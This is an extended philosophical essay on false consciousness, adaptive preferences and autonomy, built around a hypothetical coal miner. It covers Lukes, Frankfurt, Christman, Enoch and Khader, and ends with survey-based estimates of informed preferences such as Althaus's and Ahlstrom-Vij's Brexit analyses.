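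The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt thinks that Lukes draws too sharp a contrast with Foucault. *Radical Thought from Marx, Nietzsche, and Freud, through Foucault, to the Present* (Harcourt 2011) is his reply to Lukes's essay "In Defense of 'False Consciousness'". Its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Looking For Like-ness* (2011), objects that Lukes presents false consciousness and truth regimes as mutually exclusive, and finds "family resemblances" between the Frankfurt School's theory of ideology and the critique of truth regimes. Harcourt is partly right, since both kinds of critic ask how people came to take an arrangement for granted. But a researcher who traced how miners came to believe that the dust was harmless, without saying whether it was, would leave out the fact that matters most to the miners.

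### Who speaks for the miner?

Even if the researcher's evidence is good, her theory faces an objection that Colin Hay, a British political scientist, made in 1997. He called this kind of theory "deeply condescending" because it pictures the ordinary person as an "ideological dupe" and the academic as someone who can see that person's genuine interests from a "perch in the ivory tower". The underlying worry is that anyone who says what other people's real interests are claims an authority over them that they have not granted.

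The worry had precedents. The Hungarian Marxist György Lukács, who was education commissioner in Hungary's 133-day revolutionary republic of 1919, wrote a few years later that the consciousness of a class is "neither the sum nor the average" of what its members think or feel. It consists of the reactions that would be rational for people in their economic position, which he "imputed" to them. On this view, a party could speak for the workers even if every worker said they disagreed with it.

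Lukes tried to prevent outsiders from deciding what people's real interests are by insisting that B, the person subject to power, identifies B's interests, rather than A, who exercises it. Ted Benton replied in 1981 that the B who does this is hypothetical. An observer has to judge how B would choose in conditions that "do not now hold, and maybe never have", so the observer is still attributing interests to B, however good her intentions.

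Benton also described a "paradox of emancipation", a problem for anyone who wants to free the miner as well as study him. Socialists commonly hold that oppressed people must free themselves. The rules that Marx drafted in 1864 for the International Workingmen's Association begin from this premise. Many socialists also hold that power has shaped what oppressed people want. If campaigners respect the miner's present wants, his situation does not change, but if they override those wants, he has not freed himself.

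A researcher can avoid the paradox by changing a person's circumstances and leaving the conclusion to him. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray leaves him to decide what to do about it. If a miner's circumstances change and he then says he would rather keep his wage than have ventilation, the researcher must take that answer seriously. This approach works when people lack information or security that they would be glad to have, but not when they do not want their circumstances changed. Tenants who like their landlord do not want to be rid of him, and removing him to learn what they would say afterwards would overrule them, so the researcher can only argue with them.

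Roberts questions the assumption that oppressed people consent to their oppression. If they could free themselves but have not, it can seem that they must have chosen their servitude. The black abolitionist Henry Highland Garnet told American slaves that it was sinful to submit voluntarily. Roberts traces the idea of voluntary servitude to ancient writers, and its political form to the sixteenth-century French essayist Estienne de La Boétie, who asked why whole nations obey "a single puny man". La Boétie blamed custom and trickery, but thought that the secret of tyranny lay in a minority who served the tyrant for profit. As Roberts observes, these people help to enslave everybody else more than they enslave themselves. Concluding that "the people" consent to their own subjection therefore confuses the actions of this minority with the consent of everyone.

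In the coal valley, this approach would lead the researcher to study the deputies who served eviction notices and the officials who kept assessments low. The tenants' compliance needs less explaining once she knows how many people gained by helping the company. But this cannot explain why a man would say sincerely, among friends and with nothing to fear, that the company has treated him well.

Roberts does not want to abolish the distinction between what people want and what they have reason to want, either. The philosopher Michael Rosen argued in 1996 that anyone who holds a theory of ideology must treat workers' own view of their interests as inadequate, which invites others to act on their behalf. Roberts calls this an overreaction, because anyone who urges people to fight for their freedom has to ask them to put it ahead of safety and wages. Workers make the distinction themselves when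 they call someone a scab or a bootlicker. The danger is in forgetting that people want freedom so that they can get on with their lives, and in supposing, as Lukács did, that there is one correct path and that a few committed people can see it.

This account is more respectful than the one Hay attacks. A tenant who stays quiet has good reasons, and the organiser asks him to give them less weight without treating them as illusions. But both his safety and his freedom now count as real interests, and the account does not specify which should prevail. Suther (2024), in *Marxism as Idealism*, replies that Roberts has misunderstood both false consciousness and imputed consciousness in Lukács, and calls the resulting alternative "incoherent and politically disastrous", though Suther also wants to go beyond Lukács.

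### Analysis and moral judgement

Hay also objects on methodological grounds. He thinks people who disagree about right and wrong should still be able to agree about who has power. With Lukes's concept they cannot, as Lukes accepts, so their ethical disputes will look like factual ones.

Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that every other concept of power depends on values too. They test this claim on a narrow definition by Keith Dowding, a rational choice theorist. Dowding separates power from luck, by which he means getting what you want without trying. Governments that need a growing economy to win elections tend to protect business without being asked, so Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky", though some may be powerful as well. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their business. They add that the strength of this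 constraint depends on political choices, as a comparison with Scandinavia suggests, and that calling the result luck treats it as non-political.

They make a good case that Dowding's definition hides something, but their argument gives weaker support to the claim that every definition must be a moral one. A socialist and a banker could both apply Dowding's definition and agree on the results while disagreeing about whether it picks out what matters.

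Much of what Hay asks for is also compatible with the third dimension. If the evidence supported it, a mine owner and a union man could both accept that the company hid the danger and that the miner would have complained had he known. They may still disagree about whether the company wronged him. Lukes uses "domination" to cover both the facts and the moral judgement, but a researcher can report them separately.

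Lukes and Haglund use the journalist Thomas Frank's account of working people in Kansas who vote for politicians whose policies, in Frank's view, ruin them. Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets that the tax reached. A farmer who supported repeal because he thought the tax commonly broke up farms like his was mistaken, and an outsider can show this from tax records. Frank's larger charge is that such voters "strangle their own life chances". Here he assumes that they ought to care more about income than about whatever else decided their vote, but some of them may have known they would lose income and voted that way anyway.

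### The power to mislead

By 2005 Lukes held that what counts as a real interest depends on the investigator's purpose, and that no authoritative list of such interests will ever be "the last word on the matter". He still insists that the third dimension "requires an external standpoint", because the people concerned do not recognise these interests.

Lukes defends false consciousness by redefining it as the power to mislead, rather than "the arrogant assertion of a privileged access to truths". This power covers censorship and disinformation, as well as keeping people in a childlike dependence, encouraging bad reasoning, and making them think that things which could be otherwise are natural. People under this influence need not be fools. Lukes cites the American philosopher Susan Bordo, who points out that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know exactly what their culture rewards.

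This rescues the concept when the belief is about a matter of fact. To show that the company misled the miner, the researcher must show that the dust is harmful, that the company knew or could have found out, that it denied the danger or kept quiet, and that miners changed their minds when they learned the truth. Any of these claims could turn out to be false, so Polsby's charge of metaphysics fails. The researcher also does not claim a privileged view, because anyone, including the miner, can look at the X-rays.

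The new definition is less help when people believe that an arrangement is natural. We can say they are wrong to think their position unchangeable only if we know it could have changed, and often nobody knows this until somebody has tried to change it. The definition helps least with values. A miner who has learned from childhood that obedience is a virtue may hold no false beliefs about the mine. Nobody has misled him unless obedience is not a virtue, and evidence such as an X-ray cannot settle that. Yet in 1974 Lukes called this kind of influence the supreme exercise of power.

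In Lukes's 2005 view of real interests, the investigator chooses the standard for judging them. Whether people fall short of that standard because of someone's power can then be tested like any other causal claim, but the choice of standard cannot. In his 1974 view, the standard was at least supposed to come from the people being studied, once they were free to choose.

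## Can preferences be judged by how they were formed?

A researcher who does not want to choose a standard for what is good for the miner can instead ask whether his contentment is really his own. Philosophers call people autonomous when they govern themselves, acting on their own wants and values. If the researcher could show that the company produced the miner's contentment and that it is not his own, she could discount it without taking a view on ventilation, unions or the good life.

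Since the 1970s, many philosophers have defended procedural tests, which judge a preference by how a person came to have it or by whether they stand by it on reflection. These tests ignore what the preference is for, so a miner who wants to obey might pass and one who wants a union might fail. Natalie Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* that this neutrality appeals to many feminists. It lets a woman value family or religious tradition above independence and still count as autonomous, and it protects her from people who would overrule her because they think she has chosen badly. If such a test worked, Lukes would have an answer to Hay's charge of condescension, since the researcher would not be telling the miner what to want.

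### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fable illustrates what he called adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust to the options they have. Elster used the concept to argue against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. That standard implies that the fox loses nothing when somebody keeps the grapes from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them.

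Some changes in preference are harmless. The fox might taste a grape and learn that it is sour. He might also decide to train himself out of a craving that only makes him miserable, which Elster called character planning. The planner changes his preferences deliberately, whereas adaptation happens "behind the back" of a person escaping the discomfort of wanting what he cannot get. Elster therefore thought planning was easier to reconcile with autonomy. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, adds that the planner ends up with coherent preferences, unlike the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

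David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, warns that people often call a preference adaptive without saying what the alternatives are. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she learns that she lacks the talent to compose, she chooses philosophy, which she had always preferred to law. Her preferences have adapted only if she now thinks she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, a miner who prefers a dusty job to no job has not adapted, and neither has one who would like ventilation but thinks he would lose his house if he asked for it. A miner has adapted if, because ventilation was never on offer, he has come to prefer the dusty pit even to a ventilated one that he could have without losing anything, perhaps because he now thinks that working in dust is manly. Far fewer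 miners have adapted in this sense than keep quiet about ventilation.

Enoch thinks that even true adaptation is usually a little irrational. The fox has a reason to stop wanting the grapes, since wanting them is painful, but the pain is no evidence that they are sour. Similarly, being paid to believe that the number of stars is even would give him a reason to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Yet adapting may be the wisest thing a person can do, and a teenager's new love of philosophy, formed by adaptation, may be as much her own as her old love of music.

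Adaptation by itself does not show that anyone has exercised power. The fox in the fable stopped wanting the grapes because the vine was too high. A miner with a bad leg who stops wanting to play football has also adapted, and the company may not have caused his bad leg. A researcher who finds an adapted preference must still establish whether it is the person's own and who, if anyone, limited his options.

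### Wanting to want it

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have wants about their wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is truly a person's own when he identifies with it wholeheartedly, so that he wants to have it and wants it to move him to act.

To apply this test to the miner, the researcher first establishes what he wants, which is to do his work and make no trouble. She then asks how he feels about being a man who wants that. His quietness is fully his own if he is proud of being steady and loyal, but not if he is ashamed of it and wishes he cared enough to speak up. But the ashamed miner already has a grievance, if only against himself, and might have admitted it to a friend. The third dimension of power concerns the man who is at peace with his silence, and the test counts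 that silence as fully his own.

He might pass only because the company taught him to be proud of his loyalty. His higher-order desire then needs testing too, and if a third desire is needed to justify it, that one also needs testing. Critics see a threat of infinite regress here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains. Oppression can distort a person's judgements about himself as easily as his everyday decisions, so there is no obvious reason to trust them more. Frankfurt's requirement of wholeheartedness stops the regress in the sense that the person feels no further doubt, but a hypnotist could implant both a desire and a wholehearted endorsement of it.

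The philosopher Gerald Dworkin responded to this difficulty by adding a condition. People must identify with their desires with "procedural independence", meaning that influences such as hypnosis or coercive persuasion have not undermined their ability to reflect. The hypnotist's victim fails this test. The condition also ends the regress, because the researcher checks for certain kinds of influence and does not need a further endorsement.

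She does need to know which influences belong on the list. Enoch doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without using moral terms, and he complains that a bare list does not explain why the influences on it undermine autonomy and others do not. The company's textbooks may have omitted lung disease on the manager's orders, which sounds like manipulation. The preacher who told the miner that a good man obeys his master may have believed it, and sincere preaching does not sound like manipulation, but his sermons may have done more than the textbooks to keep the miner quiet.

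### Learning where a preference came from

The American philosopher John Christman shifted the test from a person's present desires to how those desires formed. In 1991 he proposed that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. In 2009 he revised the test, asking instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected critically on how they came to have it. Being alienated means judging the desire negatively or reacting against it emotionally. Christman also requires that the person be competent to reflect and that nothing distort their reflection.

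This test fits Lukes's theory better than Frankfurt's does, because it uses what the researcher has learned about the mechanism of power. She traces how the miner came to be content and finds, say, that the company paid the schoolteacher, chose the textbooks and let the preacher live rent-free. She then tells him, or works out how he would respond if he knew. If he concludes that this is why they never mentioned the miners' lungs, and no longer trusts his contentment, it fails the test and she has good reason to discount it. If he says that the company did well to teach boys to work hard and not to whine, his contentment passes.

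The revision matters for beliefs that people acquire in childhood. A boy of six can hardly resist his schoolbooks, so asking whether he would have resisted them reveals little, but at forty he can look back on them. Someone who was happy with his upbringing may turn against it when he learns what it was for, which is the kind of discovery Lukes had in mind.

The philosopher Paul Benson objected to Christman's original version with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money correcting them. She has so thoroughly absorbed the idea that a woman's worth lies in her appearance that she would not have resisted it even if she had watched herself learning it. Much the same objection applies to the revised version, because she may reflect on the fashion industry's influence and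 feel grateful for its advice.

When the miner looks back on the sermons, he too has to judge them by some standard. If he uses the standard they taught him, that good men respect their betters, he will approve of the sermons. The same power has then supplied both his preference and the standard he uses to assess it.

Christman's condition that nothing distort the reflection is meant to exclude such cases, but it is hard to say what counts as distortion. If everything that has shaped a person's standards counts, nobody reflects without distortion, but if only drugs, threats and hypnosis count, the miner's reflection is undistorted however he was brought up. To count the company's sermons as distortion but not his mother's advice, the researcher needs a further reason for treating them differently.

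In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the American philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works all hours because over the years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth had other interests until brainwashers hired by her dean secretly gave her Ann's values. The two women now want the same things and endorse them equally firmly. They differ, according to Mele, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities to assess and control her own attitudes and left her with values she is practically unable to shed.

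Mele's account deals well with Beth and the hypnotist because it explains why some influences undermine autonomy and others do not. It helps much less with the miner in the valley. He came to respect his betters gradually, by hearing arguments for it every Sunday, thinking about them and finding them convincing, so the preacher engaged his capacities rather than bypassing them. If teaching a small child counts as bypassing capacities he does not have yet, then his parents also bypassed them when they taught him to be kind. Mele's account has the most difficulty excluding influences that work slowly through a person's own reasoning, and Lukes thought that most shaping of wants happens this way.

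### The wife who passes

The American philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife is a problem for all of these tests. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. He does not defer to her in return. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy in this role and proud of doing it well. She passes Frankfurt's test because she identifies with her preference for serving her husband. She may well pass Christman's too, if she learns that her parents raised her for this role and thanks them for it.

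Some philosophers accept this result. Enoch reports that Christman explicitly holds that oppression is compatible with autonomy. Marilyn Friedman treats autonomy as a matter of degree. For her, a woman who submits because of what she most deeply cares about meets the threshold for autonomy, but she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects submission. One practical reason to set the threshold low is that people who respect autonomy are slow to interfere with others for their own good. If a happy wife does not count as autonomous, she loses some protection against people who think they know better.

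Andrea Westlund tries to explain what is wrong with the Deferential Wife without prescribing any values. In her view, an autonomous person is ready to answer for her commitments when somebody challenges them. The wife would almost certainly refer a critic to her husband, so she is not autonomous, but a religious woman who has also accepted a subordinate place may be able to defend it in her own words. Similarly, if a union man asked two miners why they put up with the dust, one might tell him to take it up with the manager, while the other might give his own reasons and listen to the reply. The distinction is useful, and a researcher could observe it. But Stoljar points out that people who have fully embraced an oppressive norm often defend it with great confidence, so the second miner may only have absorbed the norm more thoroughly than the first.

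On Stoljar's own theory, by contrast, the wife lacks autonomy insofar as false norms about womanhood move her to act, however carefully she has reflected on them. By the same reasoning, a miner who keeps quiet because he thinks workers owe their employers gratitude would lack autonomy if they owe none. Philosophers call theories like this substantive because they evaluate the content of people's values. They yield the answer many readers want in the wife's case, but they abandon the neutrality that made procedural tests attractive, because someone must decide which norms are false.

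Enoch has two good objections to judging preferences by their content. First, if somebody used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would not be the person's own, despite their excellent content. Second, almost any preference could be autonomous in some setting. In a society where nobody expects it of her, a woman might go hungry out of love for her husband so that he can eat more, and this choice would be her own even if it were foolish.

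### Injustice in the history

Enoch therefore returns to the history of a preference, but he judges that history in moral terms. He is a liberal concerned with consent. Consent can make it permissible to do things to people that would otherwise wrong them, but consent given under threat may not, since handing a wallet to an armed robber does not make it his. Enoch criticises John Stuart Mill for arguing that the state should leave Mormon polygamy alone because the women entered it voluntarily, regardless of how they had come to want it.

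He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if her deep commitments determine what happens. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. If a man has firmly resolved to stop drinking and his wife pours away his whisky, his evening fits his commitments better than it otherwise would have, but he did not have the last word.

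Enoch's main case is a woman in a highly conservative society who eats too little so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She fully endorses this and has no contrary wish at any level. She keeps her sovereignty, since the decision is hers. But a social order that violates her rights has shaped her preference, so Enoch argues that when she acts on it, she is not the author of her own life in the sense that makes such authorship valuable. Her choices lack the value of non-alienation whether or not she feels alienated. In Enoch's view, her wholehearted endorsement may only reflect how deeply she is oppressed.

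He adds that the injustice must be done to the person who has the preference, and that it must shape the preference in the right sort of way, which he admits he cannot define precisely. If a kidnapper locks you in a room with a piano and you come to love playing it, your love of the piano can still be your own, because the wrong done to you is incidental to it. On his account, autonomy is a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the larger its part in forming the preference. Other things, such as false beliefs or inner conflict, can also make a preference less autonomous. A person can make a preference her own by endorsing it later, perhaps once she understands how she came to have it.

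On this view, if the company knew the dust was dangerous and hid this from the men it sent underground, it wronged them, and the miner's contentment with the air he breathes is less than fully his own. But suppose the preacher's assurances would have convinced him anyway. Lukes still counts the company as exercising power in this case, while Enoch suggests in a note that a preference may still be autonomous if something other than the injustice would have produced it anyway. If so, the company can have power over the miner's wants without making them any less his.

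We normally have a reason not to interfere with people's choices, because their choices express who they are. Enoch concludes that this reason weakens, and may disappear, to the extent that injustice has shaped a choice. He calls this conclusion dangerous and qualifies it. The weakness of one reason against interfering is not a reason to interfere, interventions often fail or do harm, and it is difficult to find out how somebody came by a preference. Overruling the person would also still violate her sovereignty, which matters a great deal in politics. He left the question of how to weigh sovereignty against other values to later work. In a subsequent paper on nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without removing any options, Enoch argues that a nudge need not violate a person's sovereignty or stop her life from matching her commitments, but that it cuts the link between the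 two, because her life no longer matches her commitments as a result of her having the last word.

### Who decides what is unjust?

To use this criterion, the researcher has to know what counts as an injustice. Enoch admits that a full explanation of why a preference lacks autonomy would have to include a full theory of justice. He accepts this because he sees no reason for a theory of autonomy to be morally neutral, and he thinks we can usually rely on obvious injustices without settling the controversial ones.

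This concedes less than it may seem to, because the researcher judges what the company did and need not have any opinion on how the miner ought to live. Almost everybody, including a deacon who regards obedience as a duty, can agree that an employer should not lie to workers about a deadly hazard. People with different politics are much less likely to agree on whether the company also wronged the miner by owning nearly all the land, or by paying for a school that taught respect for property. Lukes's own concept of domination has the same problem. Enoch concedes the same about his Mormon example, since Mormons and their critics disagree about whether raising girls for polygamy is an injustice.

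Richard Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, argues that Enoch's reliance on injustice may be circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and offers men roles that reward self-interest. The women become moderately altruistic and the men moderately selfish, and everybody gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are really people's own, but on Enoch's account, whether they are people's own depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter.

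The circularity arises only when the supposed injustice consists in what has happened to people's preferences. If a company lies to miners about dust, the researcher can identify that wrong without asking what the miners want, so she can start from the lie. But if the complaint is only that the company raised its workers to be content, she must show that producing their contentment was unjust before she can call it a product of injustice. Lukes thought this case was the most important, and Enoch's criterion gives her little help with it.

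Pettigrew also offers a counterexample. A gay man in a homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. Since nobody can defeat such prejudice alone, he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and in time he comes to value acting together for its own sake. Oppression shaped this preference, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say it is not the man's own. Enoch could answer that the man has made it his own, since he presumably knows why he joined and endorses what he has become. This is plausible, but Enoch accepts that the endorsement must not itself lack autonomy, so we would again have to ask whether injustice shaped the endorsement too.

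If the company has hidden the danger of the dust, the tests give different results for three miners who are all content to breathe it.

| What the researcher finds | Frankfurt | Christman | Enoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wishes that he were not so easily contented | not fully his own | probably not his own | not fully his own |
| He is proud of his contentment, but disowns it when he learns of the lie | his own | not his own | not fully his own |
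| He is proud of it, and remains so after learning of the lie | his own | his own, if nothing distorted his reflection | his own only if the lie made no difference or he has since made the preference his own |

### Reasonable bargains

So far the miner's contentment has been sincere, but many people who appear to accept a bad arrangement have made a reasonable bargain with it. Feminists speak of "bargaining with patriarchy". Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, gives the example of Lydia, a lawyer and woman of colour. She straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and avoids seeming aggressive, because her colleagues and clients will otherwise think less of her. This gets her better cases and may well earn her more, but perhaps also strengthens the expectations that burden her. If she refused, she would be worse off and probably change nothing. A miner who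 laughs at the foreman's jokes to get a better place underground is in a similar position.

Khader criticizes a family of theories that make decent social conditions part of what autonomy is. Stoljar, for example, argued in 2014 that people are autonomous only if they can defy oppressive norms without loss. A miner whom the company could evict would then lack autonomy, whatever he thought and however well he had reflected, while the manager, who can say what he likes, would have it. If autonomy is what entitles people to run their own lives, the miner is less entitled to run his than the manager is. Khader finds this perverse, because part of being oppressed is having other people make your decisions for you.

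She also doubts that outsiders are good judges of what people would gain from change. In one Indian community that the philosopher Uma Narayan describes, women wear veils and live in seclusion. They know that seclusion restricts their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also depend on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity, so closing the shrine would harm them. When such women resist a reform, they may be right about the harm it would do.

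Enoch agrees with much of this. For him, choosing the best of several bad options is not adaptation, and taking that option away wrongs the person further. He points out that such a choice does not excuse whoever made the other options so bad. A miner who accepts the dust to keep his job has consented to that job over unemployment, but he has not consented to those being the only choices in his valley.

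Yet Khader's complaint about unequal protection also counts against Enoch's dangerous conclusion. Under Enoch's criterion, only people harmed by injustice can lose protection, so a company owner whose wants come from a lifetime of privilege keeps his. Enoch replies that calling a choice non-autonomous is no insult, because the fault lies in the person's situation. This answers the charge of disrespect better than the worry about who gets overruled. An official who has already decided to close the mine would find it convenient to treat every miner's bargain as a preference implanted by the company, and bargains and implanted preferences look much the same from the outside. The two can also occur together, as with the women in Narayan's example, who value the modesty and social standing that veiling gives them as well as the income.

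Some philosophers avoid this danger by not judging the person. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences*, suggests that calling a preference adaptive may mean only that it is an unreliable guide to what justice entitles someone to, which implies nothing about whether the person is rational. On this view, a county could owe the miners safe air even though none of them had asked for it, without anyone examining their minds. But the county would need a theory of what people are entitled to, and the miners' wants would no longer help to decide what they are owed.

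In *Before we judge the preference*, Heidarifar (2026) takes a related approach in medical ethics, where doctors must decide how to respond when patients ask for procedures that oppressive norms have led them to want. Heidarifar asks how someone comes to live in a world where such a preference is possible, rather than whether the preference is autonomous. To answer that question about the miner, the researcher would return to the valley's school, housing and newspaper, which Lukes also wanted her to study. She would not have to judge whether the miner's contentment is his own, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

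### What the tests leave undecided

With procedural tests, a researcher doesn't have to say what a good life for a miner would be. The tests also give the miner a part in the enquiry, because his reaction to learning how he came to be content counts as evidence. This works best when the company's influence depended on his not knowing something. If he rejects his contentment when he learns that the company lied to him, she can say that he was misled according to his own standards as well as hers.

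But the tests rely on a judgement about which influences are acceptable. Dworkin and Christman need it to decide when reflection is free of distortion, and Enoch makes it openly when he asks whether an influence was unjust. The miner cannot settle the question by reflecting more, because his reflection may itself be distorted. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that nobody has shaped his wants, and the evidence is weakest where the shaping was most thorough.

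A failure is more informative, but only about his current preference. If the miner learns how the company won his approval and disowns it, the researcher can stop treating his contentment as evidence that he has no complaint. She still does not know whether he would rather have ventilation, a union, or the money to leave the valley, and he may not know either.

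## Can surveys estimate what people would want if they knew more?

The researcher could estimate what the miner would want if he knew more by looking at men much like him who do know more. Political scientists have used this method with ordinary opinion surveys since the 1990s to estimate what they call informed or enlightened preferences.

The American political scientist Scott Althaus connects the method to the dispute over false consciousness. In *The Impact of Information Effects* (2003), he writes that students of politics since Marx have tried and failed to work out how to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Like Connolly and others, he defines interests as the preferences people would have with perfect information. He lists Lukes among those who think interests are independent of what people want, although Lukes endorsed Connolly's definition. No survey can give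 people perfect information, so researchers use a short quiz instead.

### How the method works

The researcher needs one survey in which people answer factual questions about politics, give their views on policies, and report traits such as age, income and religion. The quiz might ask which party controls Congress or what office a named person holds. She then fits an equation to the answers:

P = F(a + bK + cX + dKX)

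P is the probability that a person supports a policy. K is the person's quiz score, from 0 to 1, and X is a personal trait. F is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. b measures how far support differs between people with the lowest and highest scores, and d measures how much larger or smaller that difference is for people with trait X. Real studies include many traits, each with its own c and d. After estimating these numbers, the researcher sets K to 1 for everybody, leaves X as it is, and recalculates each person's probability. The information effect is the average change across the sample.

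Suppose a county has 600 miners and 400 shopkeepers, and a researcher asks them whether the law should force mines to install ventilation. To keep the arithmetic simple, let support equal a + bK + cX + dKX, where K measures knowledge and X is 1 for miners and 0 for shopkeepers. She estimates that a is 0.30, b is 0.10, c is −0.10 and d is 0.50. Support is therefore 0.30 + 0.10K among shopkeepers and 0.20 + 0.60K among miners.

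| | Average quiz score | Support now | Support at full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 0.3 | 38% | 80% |
| Shopkeepers | 0.8 | 38% | 40% |
| Whole county | 0.5 | 38% | 64% |

An ordinary poll would show the two groups agreeing exactly. The estimate suggests that they agree only because the miners know less, and that an informed county would pass the law. Without d, the researcher would have had to assume that knowledge changes the views of miners and shopkeepers by the same amount, and she would have underestimated the change among the miners.

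A full score on a short political quiz may not represent much knowledge. In *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij demonstrates the method on a British survey of 34,366 people, 46 per cent of whom answered all four quiz questions correctly. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who developed the standard American quizzes, defended short ones. They found that as few as five questions could predict an interviewer's judgment of how well informed someone was, and that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others.

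### What the studies found

Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed votes*, used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to estimate how each respondent would have voted if informed, based on better-informed people with similar social characteristics. He was testing two reasons to hope that ignorance does little harm in elections. Uninformed voters might use hints, such as a candidate's party, to vote as they would if informed, or their mistakes might cancel out in a large electorate. On average, a person's probability of voting for a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. The winner of each election would have been the same. In *How smart is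 the American voter?*, Bartels later put the actual votes about halfway between informed votes and coin tosses.

In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Delli Carpini and Keeter defined real interests much as Althaus later did, and argued that knowledge helps people recognise their interests and act on them. Their statistical procedure was closer to the equation above than Bartels's, because they estimated informed and uninformed opinion in a single model.

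Althaus extended the method from votes to opinions on policy. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), he analysed questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies and found that the public could look more progressive than an informed public on some issues and more conservative on others. His 2003 book covered more questions. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) reports that the average individual's probability of holding an opinion shifted by 12.8 points, and the public's overall support for a policy by 6.5 points. Informed opinion was less conservative on the environment and equal rights but more conservative on moral issues and the limits of government. The individual shifts were larger among poor people, rural people and those who had not finished high school.

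These results do not simply reproduce one side's politics, which matters to anyone who shares Polsby's suspicion that researchers find whatever interests they want to find. The effects are also modest. Other researchers found average effects of two to four points on a party's share of the vote in Canada, Sweden and the European Parliament elections. They estimated that more knowledge would have changed the likely result of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

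### Estimates of one referendum

Estimates of how people would vote if they knew more can depend heavily on which variables the model includes. Ahlstrom-Vij used a 2017 survey to study Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Of the voters he analysed, 49.4 per cent had chosen Remain, and he estimated that 54.5 per cent would have done so if fully informed. Leaving out party identity and union membership raised this difference from 5.1 points to 6.3, while adding a measure of authoritarian attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, lowered it to 2.5.

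He prefers to leave that measure out because people who had been better informed early in life might never have developed such attitudes. But someone who had grown up with different attitudes would be very different from the voter who was interviewed. Ted Benton's objection to Lukes applies here too, because the answer depends on how much of the person the researcher chooses to hold constant.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, analysed the same survey with a more elaborate model. They filled in missing answers statistically to include more people, and counted as informed only the 26 per cent who reached the score for answering all six quiz questions correctly. They estimated that support for Leave would have been 9.7 or 10.6 points lower than the actual result, depending on whether the model included partisanship. Some of this gap may be unrelated to knowledge, because the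 survey respondents may not have voted in quite the same proportions as the country. All five estimates favour Remain, but the largest is four times the smallest.

It is also unclear what Leave voters were supposed to be ignorant of. *Leave and Remain voters' knowledge of the EU after the referendum* reports that the two sides had similar knowledge of the EU on average, and that each did better on questions whose answers suited it. A quiz on general politics may therefore have measured how closely people follow politics more than whether they understood what they were voting on.

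### Is it the knowledge that matters?

The equation shows that informed people have different opinions from uninformed people, but not that information causes the difference. In the invented county, suppose that the miners' union recruits some men and teaches them about politics. Every union man has an 80 per cent probability of supporting the law, whatever his quiz score, and every other miner has a 20 per cent probability. Suppose too that the share of miners who belong to the union equals their quiz score, so that 30 per cent of those who score 0.3 are members, as are all of those with a full score. Support among miners would then be 0.20 + 0.60K, as before, but telling a miner more facts would not change his probability of supporting the law.

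If the researcher added union membership to the model, the effect of knowledge among miners would disappear. But if men join the union because they learn about the dust, she would have removed a real effect of knowledge. She cannot tell from the survey answers alone which comes first. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen faced the same difficulty with partisanship, so they reported results with and without it. They also weighted respondents so that the informed and the uninformed resembled each other in age, gender, education and income, but weighting cannot balance traits that the survey did not record.

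The philosopher David Estlund argued that it is reasonable to worry about hidden differences of this kind even if nobody can name one. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that demanding certainty would rule out every electoral system, since any of them may misrepresent the public for unknown reasons. This is a fair defense of his proposal to decide elections by estimated informed votes, but it does not help the researcher in the valley, who has to show that ignorance, and not something else, explains the miner's opinion.

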